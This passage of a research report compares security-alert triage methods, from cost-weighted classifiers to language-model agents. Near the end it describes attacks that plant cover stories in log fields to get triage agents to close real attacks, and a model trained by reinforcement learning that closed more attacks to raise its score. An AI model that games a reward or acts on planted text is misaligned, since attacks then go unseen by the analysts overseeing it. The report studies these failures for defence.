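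The extra reviews can do even more harm. Suppose 300 reviews find the eight familiar attacks, while the two new ones are among 2,000 alerts that look the same. A center with 500 reviews a day would normally use 300 on the familiar group and 200 on the other, finding 8.2 attacks on average, with 10% recall on new attacks. To maximize the lowest recall, it would have to review the same share of each group. Recall would then be about 22% in both, and the center would find 2.2 attacks a day on average. If nothing limits the workload, worst-group training that balances error rates would forward about 1,900 alerts a day, which would take roughly 320 hours to review.

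Few managers would accept either result. Severity weights allow a compromise, but a review in the familiar group is about 27 times as likely to find an attack, so severity-weighted recall would favor moving reviews to new attacks only if a new attack were more than 27 times as harmful as a familiar one.

A center can exceed its budget even if it fixes that budget in advance. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) set alert thresholds for financial securities on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. In one case, the target was 0.5 false alerts per security per year, but the actual rate was 0.91.

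### How a system can score well and still lose genuine items

The way categories are drawn can hide a filter's poor recall on one kind of case. In the table, filter A's worst category is server intrusions, at 50%. If the missed intrusion is moved into the category with the password thefts, recall is 75% in that category and 100% for the one remaining intrusion. Filter A's worst-category score rises from 50% to 75%, the same score filter B would get under the new categories. This can happen unintentionally, although organizations have reclassified cases to meet targets.

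Outsiders can choose the categories before anyone sees the results, but a fixed list can go out of date. TREC did roughly this with 25 categories, and marked six as "actionable" because their tweets had the highest average priority. *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022) reports that two categories outside the six had overtaken one of them by the final year. An average can also hide a few critical messages in a category that is mostly trivial.

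Severity weights are easier to game if the filter assigns them. If filter A rates the missed intrusion at 1 instead of 12, its severity-weighted recall rises from 40% to 89%, which hides the damage from the miss. This can happen without deliberate gaming, because a filter that misjudges an attack as harmless will probably give it both a low rank and a low severity rating.

Human labels break that link only if people see the items. TREC paid assessors to judge tweets' priority, but it could afford only one assessor per tweet, so nobody could measure how often assessors would have disagreed. In 2021 the assessors labelled about 2,600 of roughly 35,000 tweets per event, and the track chose them from the top of the competing systems' rankings. A rescue request that every system ranked low would probably never get a label, so it wouldn't count as a miss. Buntain and colleagues acknowledge that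 this method may miss content unique to one crisis. For most events they looked twice as far down the rankings and found much the same mix of categories, which is mildly reassuring, but this check still relied on the systems' rankings.

New kinds of warning may not fit any existing category. TREC's 2021 scoring code ignores any category outside its list and treats a tweet of unknown priority as low priority. These rules are reasonable for messy data in a research contest, but in a security center they would remove a new kind of attack from the worst-category score and give it almost no weight in a severity score.

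A center can add an "other" category and treat unknown severity as high until somebody investigates. This helps with attacks that analysts have seen but can't classify, but not with attacks they have never seen. If the filter closes both new attacks every day and nobody opens them, every tail-focused score covers only the eight familiar ones and can be perfect. CVaR needs no categories, but it does need a loss for each alert, and the recorded loss for an undiscovered attack is zero.

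Uniform random review can supply the missing examples, but slowly. At one find every 95 days, collecting 59 examples of the new attacks would take more than 15 years, unless analysts learn from the first find how to search for the rest.

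## Benchmark experiments with trained classifiers and simulated review

Researchers can test a triage design by replaying old data with known labels, without waiting for new attacks. The filter sorts the recorded items, and whenever the design calls for a human review, the computer looks up the stored label instead. Researchers can therefore compare many designs on the same alerts with little effort, including designs too risky for a live network.

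### Cost weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that cost weights can lose their effect on large neural networks as training continues. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one animal to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the effect of most weights had disappeared. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, while models with the same weight but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure slightly overstates agreement across weights, because each of the 17 labels was a majority vote over nine runs.

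This happens because a large network can usually learn to classify every training image correctly and then keep reducing its loss by making its outputs more extreme. The loss on each image then shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m measures how far the output lies on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by about 5.5, the natural logarithm of 256. That is a large change when m is about 5 but a trivial one when m is far larger.

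L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting in these experiments, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. The strength of a 100:1 ratio therefore depends on a penalty setting unrelated to the cost of a miss, and also on when training stops. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually train such a model for three or four passes, so a briefly trained filter probably keeps much of the effect of its weighting.

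Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later proved part of this for linear models. If a straight line can separate the two classes, the weights affect how quickly training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. Their upper limit on the remaining gap shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving that limit means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. If the classes overlap, the weights do affect the final boundary, because the model must misclassify some items and the weights influence which ones.

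*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128 to 1, and the differences were gone by about the 230th pass. Vo also trained networks on unequal numbers of cats and dogs, up to 16 to 1. These networks favored the more common animal, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't correct this, even with L2 regularization. The same correction did work for a small network on simple two-dimensional data. The project was small, with three runs per setting, and its largest imbalance was mild compared with the 999 to 1 in the worked example.

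How much this matters for triage depends on whether the filter can separate its training data. A deep network that reads the full text of every alert probably can, but simpler filters often can't because some genuine and benign alerts have identical input features. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* used 74,909 real alerts, and the seven features available to two of its three methods took only 503 distinct combinations. With so much overlap, a weight should keep its effect however long training lasts.

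Experiments on alerts don't settle whether weighting the training loss helps. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a tree-based filter with ordinary loss, class weights and focal loss. On each of two alert datasets, the three F1 scores were within 0.3 points of each other, far less than the variation between test splits. But they also chose a separate threshold for each version to maximize F1, which could have cancelled any shift the weights caused. It is safer to apply the cost ratio to the threshold after training, as Elkan recommended, and then check recall on attacks the model hasn't seen.

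### Cutting false alarms by asking for labels

PACT is a procedure for updating a filter while it is in use. It monitors the filter's scores and requests a small batch of labels from analysts when the average score shifts. Half the batch consists of the alerts closest to the threshold, and the other half consists of the alerts with the highest scores. Once 32 labels have accumulated, PACT makes a small update to the filter.

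Ndichu and colleagues replayed two public datasets in time order. AIT-ADS has about 588,000 alerts, with several waves of attacks over 23 days. BOTSv1 has about 5.1 million events over 29 days, and its attack lasted 47 minutes. Each filter started with 100 examples of attacks. They computed recall within each stretch of 10,000 events that contained an attack, then averaged the results.

| Dataset and method | False alarms per million benign events | Average recall | Attack alerts missed | Labels requested |
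|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS, unchanged filter | 9,532 | 82.4% | 41 | 0 |
| AIT-ADS, higher threshold only | 536 | 69.7% | 319 | 0 |
| AIT-ADS, random labels on a schedule | 9,532 | 82.4% | 41 | 2,000 |
| AIT-ADS, random labels after a shift | 16,590 | 82.4% | 37 | 682 |
| AIT-ADS, PACT | 5,467 | 72.2% | 45 | 532 |
| BOTSv1, unchanged filter | 27,023 | 89.1% | 3,280 | 0 |
| BOTSv1, higher threshold only | 28 | 33.7% | 22,273 | 0 |
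| BOTSv1, random labels on a schedule | 316,540 | 100% | 0 | 2,000 |
| BOTSv1, random labels after a shift | 999,455 | 100% | 0 | 782 |
| BOTSv1, PACT | 21,271 | 89.1% | 3,280 | 382 |

PACT reduced false alarms by 43% on AIT-ADS and 21% on BOTSv1. On AIT-ADS this meant 1,957 fewer false alarms, or about 326 hours of review at ten minutes each. Labeling the 532 alerts would have taken at most 89 of those hours, and analysts would have reviewed some of the labeled alerts anyway.

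On AIT-ADS, PACT lowered recall averaged across stretches of the dataset by ten points, but recall over all attack alerts, the usual measure, barely changed. The replayed part of the dataset contained about 5,720 attack alerts. PACT missed 45 of them and the unchanged filter missed 41, so overall recall fell from 99.3% to 99.2%. The average fell much further because a few stretches contained very few attack alerts, and PACT missed a large share of those. A quiet intrusion that sets off three alerts would look like one of these stretches.

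Recall didn't change on BOTSv1, but this was a coincidence of timing. Most of PACT's updates came outside the 47-minute attack, so they couldn't affect how the filter handled it.

When Ndichu and colleagues updated the BOTSv1 filter after each shift with labels from random review, it eventually flagged almost every benign event, which made its perfect recall worthless. They suggest that these labels gave the filter too little information about alerts near the threshold. Another likely cause is that they kept the threshold at about 0.000006 after each update, so even a slight rise in the scores could have pushed everything over it. This experiment used random review only to retrain a filter, so it has little bearing on whether random review can measure misses.

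A more serious problem is that PACT chooses alerts to label near the threshold or at the top of the ranking, so an alert that scores far below the threshold has practically no chance of review. A new kind of attack could easily score that low. PACT could keep requesting labels for years without finding it, and the center couldn't use those labels to estimate how many such attacks it was missing.

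The evidence also comes from only two datasets and three random seeds. In offline tests, the focal-loss filters raised about 150 false alarms per million benign events on AIT-ADS and 654 on BOTSv1. When Ndichu and colleagues trained filters on the early data and replayed the rest in order, the rates were about 64 and 41 times as high, respectively. Offline tests on other benchmarks may also understate false alarms.

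### Rankings that miss most of the attacks

A model that its developer had trained specifically for security work also performed poorly on AIT-ADS. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested this language model, which has about 4 billion parameters and can score an item without generating text. The test covered 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups by host, alert type and five-minute period. Attacks accounted for 1,621 of the groups. The review budget was about a quarter of the groups each hour, or 12,030 in total.

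Ranking the groups only by their number of alerts found 42.4% of the attack groups, while the model's ranking found 6.0%. Picking groups at random would have found about 25%, so the center would have done far better without the model. Larger versions, with 30 billion and 800 billion parameters, found between 5.7% and 8.1%, even when Mayoral-Vilches let them write longer answers.

The models saw only the type of alert and a rough count, which produced 181 different descriptions for all 47,064 groups. On average, 260 groups shared each description, so one wrong judgment could cause reviewers to miss hundreds of them. The result is weak evidence about what language models can do with full details, but it shows why a center should compare any model with a simple count and with random selection. All three can reduce the workload by 75%, so that figure alone doesn't show that a model is better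 than the other two methods.

Ranking by alert count probably did well here because the recorded attacks came in noisy bursts, and an intruder who works slowly would rank at the bottom. The 30-billion-parameter model found only 7.8% of the attack groups, but those groups came from 30 of the 48 stages of the attacks. If one alert is enough to lead an analyst to the rest of a stage, recall by group greatly understates how useful the model was.

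A method can meet a workload limit and still have the same kind of loss. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* required at least 90% of the alerts that each method forwarded to be threats. It compared an isolation forest (an anomaly detector), a neural network trained on benign alerts and a policy trained by reward. Each selected 32 of the 503 alert patterns and met the limit. But the isolation forest and the neural network had no patterns in common, and the policy shared very few with either, so each method left out nearly everything the other two selected.

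The limit applied only to precision, so it set no minimum for recall. In one test, the isolation forest forwarded 10,487 alerts, about 96% of which were threats. The dataset contained 37,205 threats, so nearly three-quarters of them stayed in the suppressed pool. About half of the alerts in this dataset were threats. A center with much rarer attacks would find the precision limit harder to meet, and meeting it still wouldn't guarantee any level of recall.

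The two detectors that relied on the seven features also did worse than random selection when the researchers moved them from a telecommunications company to a government health agency. At the agency, 66.4% of all alerts were threats, compared with 61.4% and 63.0% of the alerts that the two detectors selected. The agency's software recorded some features differently, and the researchers had used rough substitutes for them.

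### Recall floors with a weak score or few examples

One of the PACT comparisons effectively used a recall floor. For the "higher threshold only" rows, Ndichu and colleagues chose the highest threshold that kept at least 95% of the filter's earlier recall on the most recent training data. On BOTSv1 this nearly eliminated false alarms, but average recall fell by 55 points and the filter missed over two-thirds of the attack alerts. The training data contained only 100 examples, and the later attack alerts evidently scored lower. On AIT-ADS, the same method still caught 94.4% of all attack alerts, which could look acceptable against a 95% floor even though average recall was under 70%.

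The lung cancer study by Li and colleagues had even fewer examples, with 123 patients, 28 of whom died. Their system cleared an average of 39% of the patients who later died, over 200 random divisions of the data. In 5% of the divisions, it cleared at least 77% of them. The cleared group wasn't especially safe either, with a death rate of about 15%, compared with 23% among all patients.

Separate thresholds for the two outcomes had sent nearly everyone to review, so Li and colleagues tested whether more calibration data would help. Increasing the calibration set from 31 patients to 61 raised the expected number of deaths in it from about 7 to 14. The share of patients needing review fell only from 95% to 85%, and the system now cleared 6.6% of those who died. Because patients used to set the thresholds could not also be used to test them, the larger calibration set left only 31 patients for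 testing, with about seven expected deaths among them.

The experiments also included a method designed for changes in prevalence. It assumes that patients who die look the same in the old and new data, and that survivors do too. With one of the two prediction models, it sent only 8% of patients to review, which a center that looked only at workload would have considered a success, but it cleared 84.5% of those who died. With the other model, it sent everyone to review.

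When a score separates harmful cases from harmless ones poorly, meeting a recall floor means flagging many harmless cases, even when there are enough examples. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for hazardous sequences, usually by comparing them with known hazards. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) set a 5% limit on misses and tested it on groups of hazards missing from the reference data. The comparison score couldn't distinguish hazardous requests in these groups from harmless ones, so the only threshold that satisfied the limit flagged every harmless request.

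Hasan then added two signals that used the written description of each request. The combined score missed no hazards in any of the ten groups. It flagged no harmless requests in nine groups and one out of 20 in the tenth. The floor stayed the same, so the better information removed the extra work.

These figures are uncertain, partly because the test groups contained only 5 to 29 hazards. Finding all five hazards in a group shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true miss rate is at most about 45%, and finding all 29 lowers that limit to just under 10%. Hasan's formal guarantee adjusts for the difference between the calibration data and each new group, which raises the certified limit on misses from 5% to between 24% and 49%. The descriptions also came from a curated database whose keywords determined which requests counted as hazardous, and this may have made the task easier.

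The estimate of extra work is just as uncertain. The group with 29 hazards also had 58 harmless requests, and flagging none of them is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a stream of 10,000 items a day, that rate would produce about 500 reviews a day, the entire budget in the worked example.

Another way to reduce the false alarms that come with a recall floor is to account for the floor during training. Designers normally choose a threshold after training, so the model never learns to avoid false alarms at that threshold. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two steps. Its method splits each small batch of training data in half, uses one half to set the threshold by conformal risk control, and measures performance at that threshold on the other half. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to improve that performance, accounting for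 how each adjustment also moves the threshold.

Yeh and colleagues train the model for the exact threshold it will use. They tested this on software that outlines tumors in medical images, with a limit on the average share of tumor pixels missed, and got significantly fewer false positives than by setting the threshold after training. Autor and colleagues got better results by applying costs after training, but the two findings need not conflict, because the cost weights in their X-ray study changed the importance of every error of a given kind and did not target a specific threshold. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on security alerts.

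A recall floor based on an average can also permit severe failures in individual cases. A 5% limit on the average share of missed tumor pixels would allow the software to miss one tumor in 20 completely if it outlined the others perfectly. Yeh and colleagues extend the method to CVaR, which could address this, but they applied that version to the financial risks of battery storage, not to the tumor images.

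### Random audits that use up the time saved

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) tested how much random review an organization needs before it can let software act alone. The system approves transactions with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. It may automate a range of scores only if random audits give enough evidence that the error rate in that range is within a limit. Otherwise, those transactions stay in manual review.

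Deng first proves that past labels alone cannot establish the current error rate. A bank's existing records are the same whether none or all of the transactions it approved today turn out to be fraudulent, so no rule based on those records alone can guarantee a limit on today's error rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari made a similar argument about alerts that nobody had opened. Deng's proof applies even to a center that opened every closed alert last month, because this month's attacks may be different.

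The center therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Suppose it will accept errors in up to 1% of automated decisions and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a day. If the audits are 30 days old on average, the rate may have risen by 0.6 points, so the center has to show from the audits that it was below 0.4%. If they are 50 days old, the rate may have risen by a full point, and no number of audits is enough. If the rate can actually rise twice as fast as assumed, the 30-day-old audits only guarantee an error rate below 1.6%, instead of 1%.

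Repeated checks also require more evidence. A single test needs 299 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a 1% limit. Deng's method keeps the total risk of a wrong approval at 5% over all future periods, all candidate thresholds and both kinds of automated action. With 20 candidate thresholds, a test in the tenth period needs about 1,170 clean audits, even if the error rate never changes. If allowing for a possible rise in the error rate lowers the tested limit to 0.4%, the test needs about 2,940.

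Deng replayed three public datasets, two of card payments and one of Bitcoin transactions, and simulated the audits by revealing stored labels after a delay. The table gives the results when the method allows for no change in the error rate. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the total workload is the transactions left in manual review plus the audits of automated ones.

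| Dataset | Decisions automated | Total review workload | Share of automated decisions audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% | about 10% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% | about 20% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% | about 30% |

Workload is a percentage of all transactions, so even the worst result cuts reviews by more than half. But on Elliptic++, analysts would spend more time auditing automated decisions than reviewing the transactions left for manual review. These audit rates are far higher than the rate in the worked example, where 50 checks a day cover about 0.5% of the closed alerts.

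Deng found that auditing too little or too much wastes analysts' time. With too few audits, evidence accumulates slowly and transactions stay in manual review for longer. More audits allow earlier automation, but once the system has automated everything it safely can, each additional audit only adds work. On IEEE-CIS, raising the audit rate from 10% to 50% without automating anything further would increase the workload from 24% to about 58%. A longer delay before labels arrive makes this trade-off worse, because the center does the audits now but can't use the results until later.

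A center could satisfy Deng's limit for approvals and still miss every attack. The limit applies to the share of approved transactions that are fraudulent. Like negative predictive value, this share barely reflects missed attacks when attacks are rare, so closing every alert in the worked example would be well within a 1% limit. Deng also reports results by transaction value, which could reveal a few very large frauds, but a triage center would also need a limit on recall.

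### What a replay leaves out

A replay treats its labels as correct, so a filter gets credit for closing an attack that an analyst wrongly closed. The labels may also reflect habit more than investigation. In the telecommunications data behind *Constraint-Aware Evaluation*, the category that the monitoring software assigned to each alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. The categories may be very accurate, or analysts may largely have followed them. The researchers recommend auditing whether past verdicts influenced the categories, because replaying the data can't distinguish these explanations.

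Attackers in a replay also can't respond to the filter. One simulation of alert selection under limited analyst time, described in Ndichu and colleagues' survey of alert screening, assumes that the threat never changes. Counting alerts worked well on AIT-ADS, but an attacker who knew the rule could spread an intrusion over several days or set off thousands of harmless alerts elsewhere. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* argues that its three methods protect against such tactics because they select different alerts, so one method might catch an attacker who evades another. This is plausible, but nobody in the recorded data was trying to evade any of the methods.

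Simulated analysts also perform much better than real ones. The stored label is as accurate on the five-hundredth review of the day as on the first, and it is available immediately, whereas a real investigation takes about ten minutes. PACT's results count an attack as found as soon as the filter forwards it. On BOTSv1, real analysts would have had to review 71,010 false alarms as well, which would take about 11,800 hours at ten minutes each, and some would probably have started closing alerts without reading them properly.

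In a small blinded study in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation*, four analysts reviewed queues of real alerts. On the comparison queue, one reviewer's escalations were correct 14% of the time and another's 80%, and their agreement was no better than chance. A replay with one stored verdict per alert leaves out this disagreement, so its recall figures are accurate only if reviewers recognize every attack the filter forwards.

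## Experiments with language-model agents that close alerts

Unlike a classifier, which scores the features its designer supplies, a language-model agent chooses what to look up. It can therefore miss an attack by searching in the wrong place as well as by misjudging what it finds.

The agent starts with one alert, such as an unusual email login. It queries the center's logs, perhaps for the account's other activity in the past hour, reads the result, and then either runs another query or gives a verdict. If it escalates the alert, an analyst receives the alert with the agent's written reasons. If it closes the alert, nobody may look at it again.

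In October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for this process. It contains 1,247 alerts, sampled from those that working alert software produced when four days of recorded network activity were replayed through it. Agents could search the logs but couldn't see the labels. Of the sampled alerts, 225 (18%) came from an attack, a share about 180 times as high as in the worked example.

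The developers tested five standard approaches, all with GPT-4.1. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict. ReAct makes up to five and uses each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. Self-Refine criticizes and revises its verdict. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it. AIDA is the developers' own design. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's totals, and the last two rows apply hypothetical rules to its published counts.

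| Method | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated | Share of all alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 | 18.4% |
| Escalate if any of the five standard approaches would | 26 (11.6%) | 143 | 27.4% |
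| Escalate every alert from two web-error rules | 5 (2.2%) | 0 | 17.6% |

More computation didn't help the standard approaches. CoVe processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt but missed 67 more attacks. Most of these additional misses came from its self-review, which reduced the number of attacks it found from 121 to 67. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

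GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better. But in Canale's simulated network, the much newer Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that reached it.

### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

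Across all five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing the same number of alerts at random would have missed about as many. Finding no records was therefore almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. An empty result can mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

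This habit would be hard to notice in a real center, where nearly every closed alert is benign anyway.

Empty searches may not have caused these misses, because alerts that leave few traces may be harder to judge anyway. Comparing Direct-Prompt with ReAct gives some evidence that they did. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79. But ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why it missed more attacks overall.

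The agents also did no extra work before closing an alert, although nobody checks that decision. The number of searches before closing was within about 25% of the number before escalating, and in four of the five approaches, the agents made fewer successful searches before closing than before escalating.

### Asking for more evidence to close than to escalate

AIDA sets different standards of evidence for the two verdicts. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close, it needs evidence that the activity is harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. Its instructions state that finding no related events doesn't show that an alert is benign. It works in four steps:

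1. A language model called the Strategist chooses up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and records every result in a permanent log, including empty and failed searches.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the log entries that support it.
3. A second role, the Adversary, checks the verdict against the log without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
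4. A Judge closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the standard approaches escalated 8.5% to 14.0% and a perfect agent would have escalated 18.0%. Compared with Direct-Prompt, AIDA found 84 more attack alerts and raised 11 more false alarms, which added less than two hours of needless review.

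When attacks are rare, AIDA raises more false alarms for each additional attack it finds. It escalated about 1.2% of the benign alerts. At that rate, the center in the worked example would get about 117 false alarms a day, along with nearly all of its 10 attacks. Direct-Prompt would raise about 10 false alarms and find six attacks. AIDA would therefore require about 29 more needless reviews for each additional attack it found. That is still worthwhile at a cost ratio of 100 to 1, and all of its escalated alerts would fit easily within the budget of 500. The model calls would cost about $1,090 a day at the reported price of 11 cents per alert.

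A real center might see many more false alarms than this. Three detection rules produced 96% of the benign alerts, so the sample covered little of the variety of harmless activity that a company generates. The attack alerts were even less varied. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, so a policy of escalating everything from those two rules would have missed fewer attacks than AIDA and raised fewer false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that policy without knowing the labels, and it would fail wherever ordinary visitors cause the same errors. But because such a simple policy would have done so well on this sample, AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is weak evidence that it can find subtle attacks.

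AIDA missed a larger share of the rarer types of attack. Two kinds of website scanning accounted for 220 attack alerts, and AIDA missed three of them. The other five alerts came from scans of network services and from an intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of those. Three of the seven missed alerts had log entries otherwise identical to benign ones, so the alert alone couldn't have revealed the attack. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but a center that tracked recall for its worst category would have recorded 0%.

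#### Where the improvement came from

In the main test, the review stages cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed, so the low miss rate came entirely from the Strategist. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. In one case, the Strategist had flagged seven logins to the same account within three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that all seven had succeeded from one internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects.

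A smaller test on 300 of the alerts supports this. The Strategist alone found 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the complete system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The gain over Direct-Prompt probably comes mostly from the Strategist's instructions and its larger search allowance. The instructions describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and tell the model to escalate if the alert itself contains signs of attack tools. They also mention scanning and suspicious web addresses, which fits nearly all the attacks in this test. The developers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network.

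On a second network, with different attacks and a prevalence of 5.9%, AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, although 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then agreed with the Strategist's verdict because they had only its evidence.

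The same instructions can also produce very different results with different models. AIDA found only 9% of the attacks in the 300-alert sample with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B, it found all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

#### Supplying the evidence on purpose

If a triage agent needs a harmless explanation to close an alert, an attacker can try to supply one. Canale tested this on other triage agents by letting a model write text into fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's name or the stated reason for an action. The attacking model saw only whether the triage agent closed the alert, and could try again. Direct commands to close the alert rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that engineers had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent fix. On attacks it had previously caught, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite,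 a cheaper model, closed 22% of the alerts after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and no more within four.

Nobody seems to have tested AIDA against an intruder who plants a cover story in the log. Its Adversary checks that claims match the log, and a claim based on the cover story would match. A better safeguard would be to accept explanations only from a source the intruder can't edit, such as the company's record of approved maintenance.

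#### What happens to undecided alerts

The evidence standard matters most when an investigation is inconclusive. *CORTEX* divides an investigation among several specialized agents and escalates if any of them finds grounds to. However, it labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined", one of its four categories that require no action, so an attack that leaves few traces could easily receive that label.

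In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) test an agent that triages money-laundering alerts. The agent can dismiss an alert, escalate it or keep monitoring the customer, and it must list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. They also change a key fact, for example by removing a payment to a high-risk party, and check whether the verdict and the reasons change accordingly. An agent that closed an alert regardless of the evidence would fail this check. However, their tests used synthetic data, and a security center would have to design its own changes for each type of alert.

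### Instructions that must catch every past threat

*REFINE*, from September 2026, enforces its standard with a test instead of a sentence in a prompt. A language model writes and rewrites the instructions for a triage agent, and only a version that catches every known threat among 100 past alerts can go into use. It works like this:

1. The model reads all 100 alerts with the analysts' verdicts and drafts the instructions.
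2. The agent tries a batch of five alerts, with priority for threats it has missed. The model then rewrites the instructions up to three times. A rewrite survives only if recall on the batch doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
3. The first gate discards the batch's work unless one of the rewrites caught every threat in it.
4. The surviving version then runs on all 100 alerts. When the search ends, a second gate rejects every version that missed a threat and selects the most accurate of the rest.

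If no version passes, people triage everything. The second gate is necessary because a batch of five is so small. In one run, two versions judged their whole batch correctly but only 21% and 22% of the full set.

The developers repeated the process three times for each of four types of alert from a real company, then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives the averages. The third column shows the highest miss rate that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a perfect score on past alerts. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

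| Type of alert | Past threats, all caught | Miss rate still possible | Later threats | Later recall | Later benign alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 5.8% | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 7.2% | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Credential theft | 8 | 31.2% | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Remote control of hacked machines | 9 | 28.3% | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The 31.2% limit for credential theft comes from the same formula as the limit after clean random reviews. An agent that misses 31.2% of threats still has a 5% chance of catching eight in a row, because 0.688^8 is about 0.05. Even this limit is too low, because the model had seen those eight threats when it wrote the instructions and the gate chose among several versions of the instructions.

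On the suspicious-program alerts, a perfect score on past threats was a poor guide to later performance. Catching all 40 past threats should have meant a miss rate of at most 7.2%, but the agent later missed 19.3%. The developers also applied their final gate to instructions from a rival method, ACE, and the versions that passed the same 40-threat test later caught only 57.5% of threats. REFINE caught 80.7%, but an agent without special instructions caught 77.3%, so the whole procedure added just over three points of recall.

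The three perfect later scores are better evidence because the developers didn't use those threats to write the instructions. Catching all 19 new credential thefts lowers the highest plausible miss rate to about 15%, but it is still 45% for remote-control threats because there were only five new ones.

The analyst time required varied widely. Analysts would still have had to read 81% of the later phishing alerts. For credential theft, the share of benign alerts that the agent closed fell from about 90% in the past sample to 47% later, mainly because 88% of the later benign alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared before, and the agent sent most of these to people. Sending benign alerts to people takes up their time but doesn't cause missed attacks, and a triage system should react this way to something unfamiliar.

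As in the replays with classifiers, the labels were the analysts' verdicts, including their mistakes. The samples also contained far more threats than the company's ordinary stream of alerts.

After deployment, people check a sample of the alerts the agent has closed. A single missed threat, or a significant drop in accuracy, triggers a new search on recent alerts. For suspicious programs, about 15% of the closed alerts in the later test were threats, so 20 random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one. But in the worked example, finding a missed threat would take about 95 days at 50 checks a day.

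### Training an agent on a triage reward

Canale provides the most direct test of whether an agent can learn to game a triage objective. It trained a small model with 4 billion parameters first on correct verdicts and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers according to a score. The model earned 1 point for a correct verdict, half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack. A smaller part of the score depended on the evidence the model cited.

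These numbers favor closing alerts. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and p/2 for sending it to review, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. Compared with the correct action, a miss loses only 1.5 times as much reward as a needless review.

Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen in training. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. It also closed more false alarms, up from 89% to between 94% and 99%, so a manager who watched only the workload would have seen an improvement. A second round of ordinary training on correct verdicts lowered wrongful closures to 13% without reducing the share of false alarms closed.

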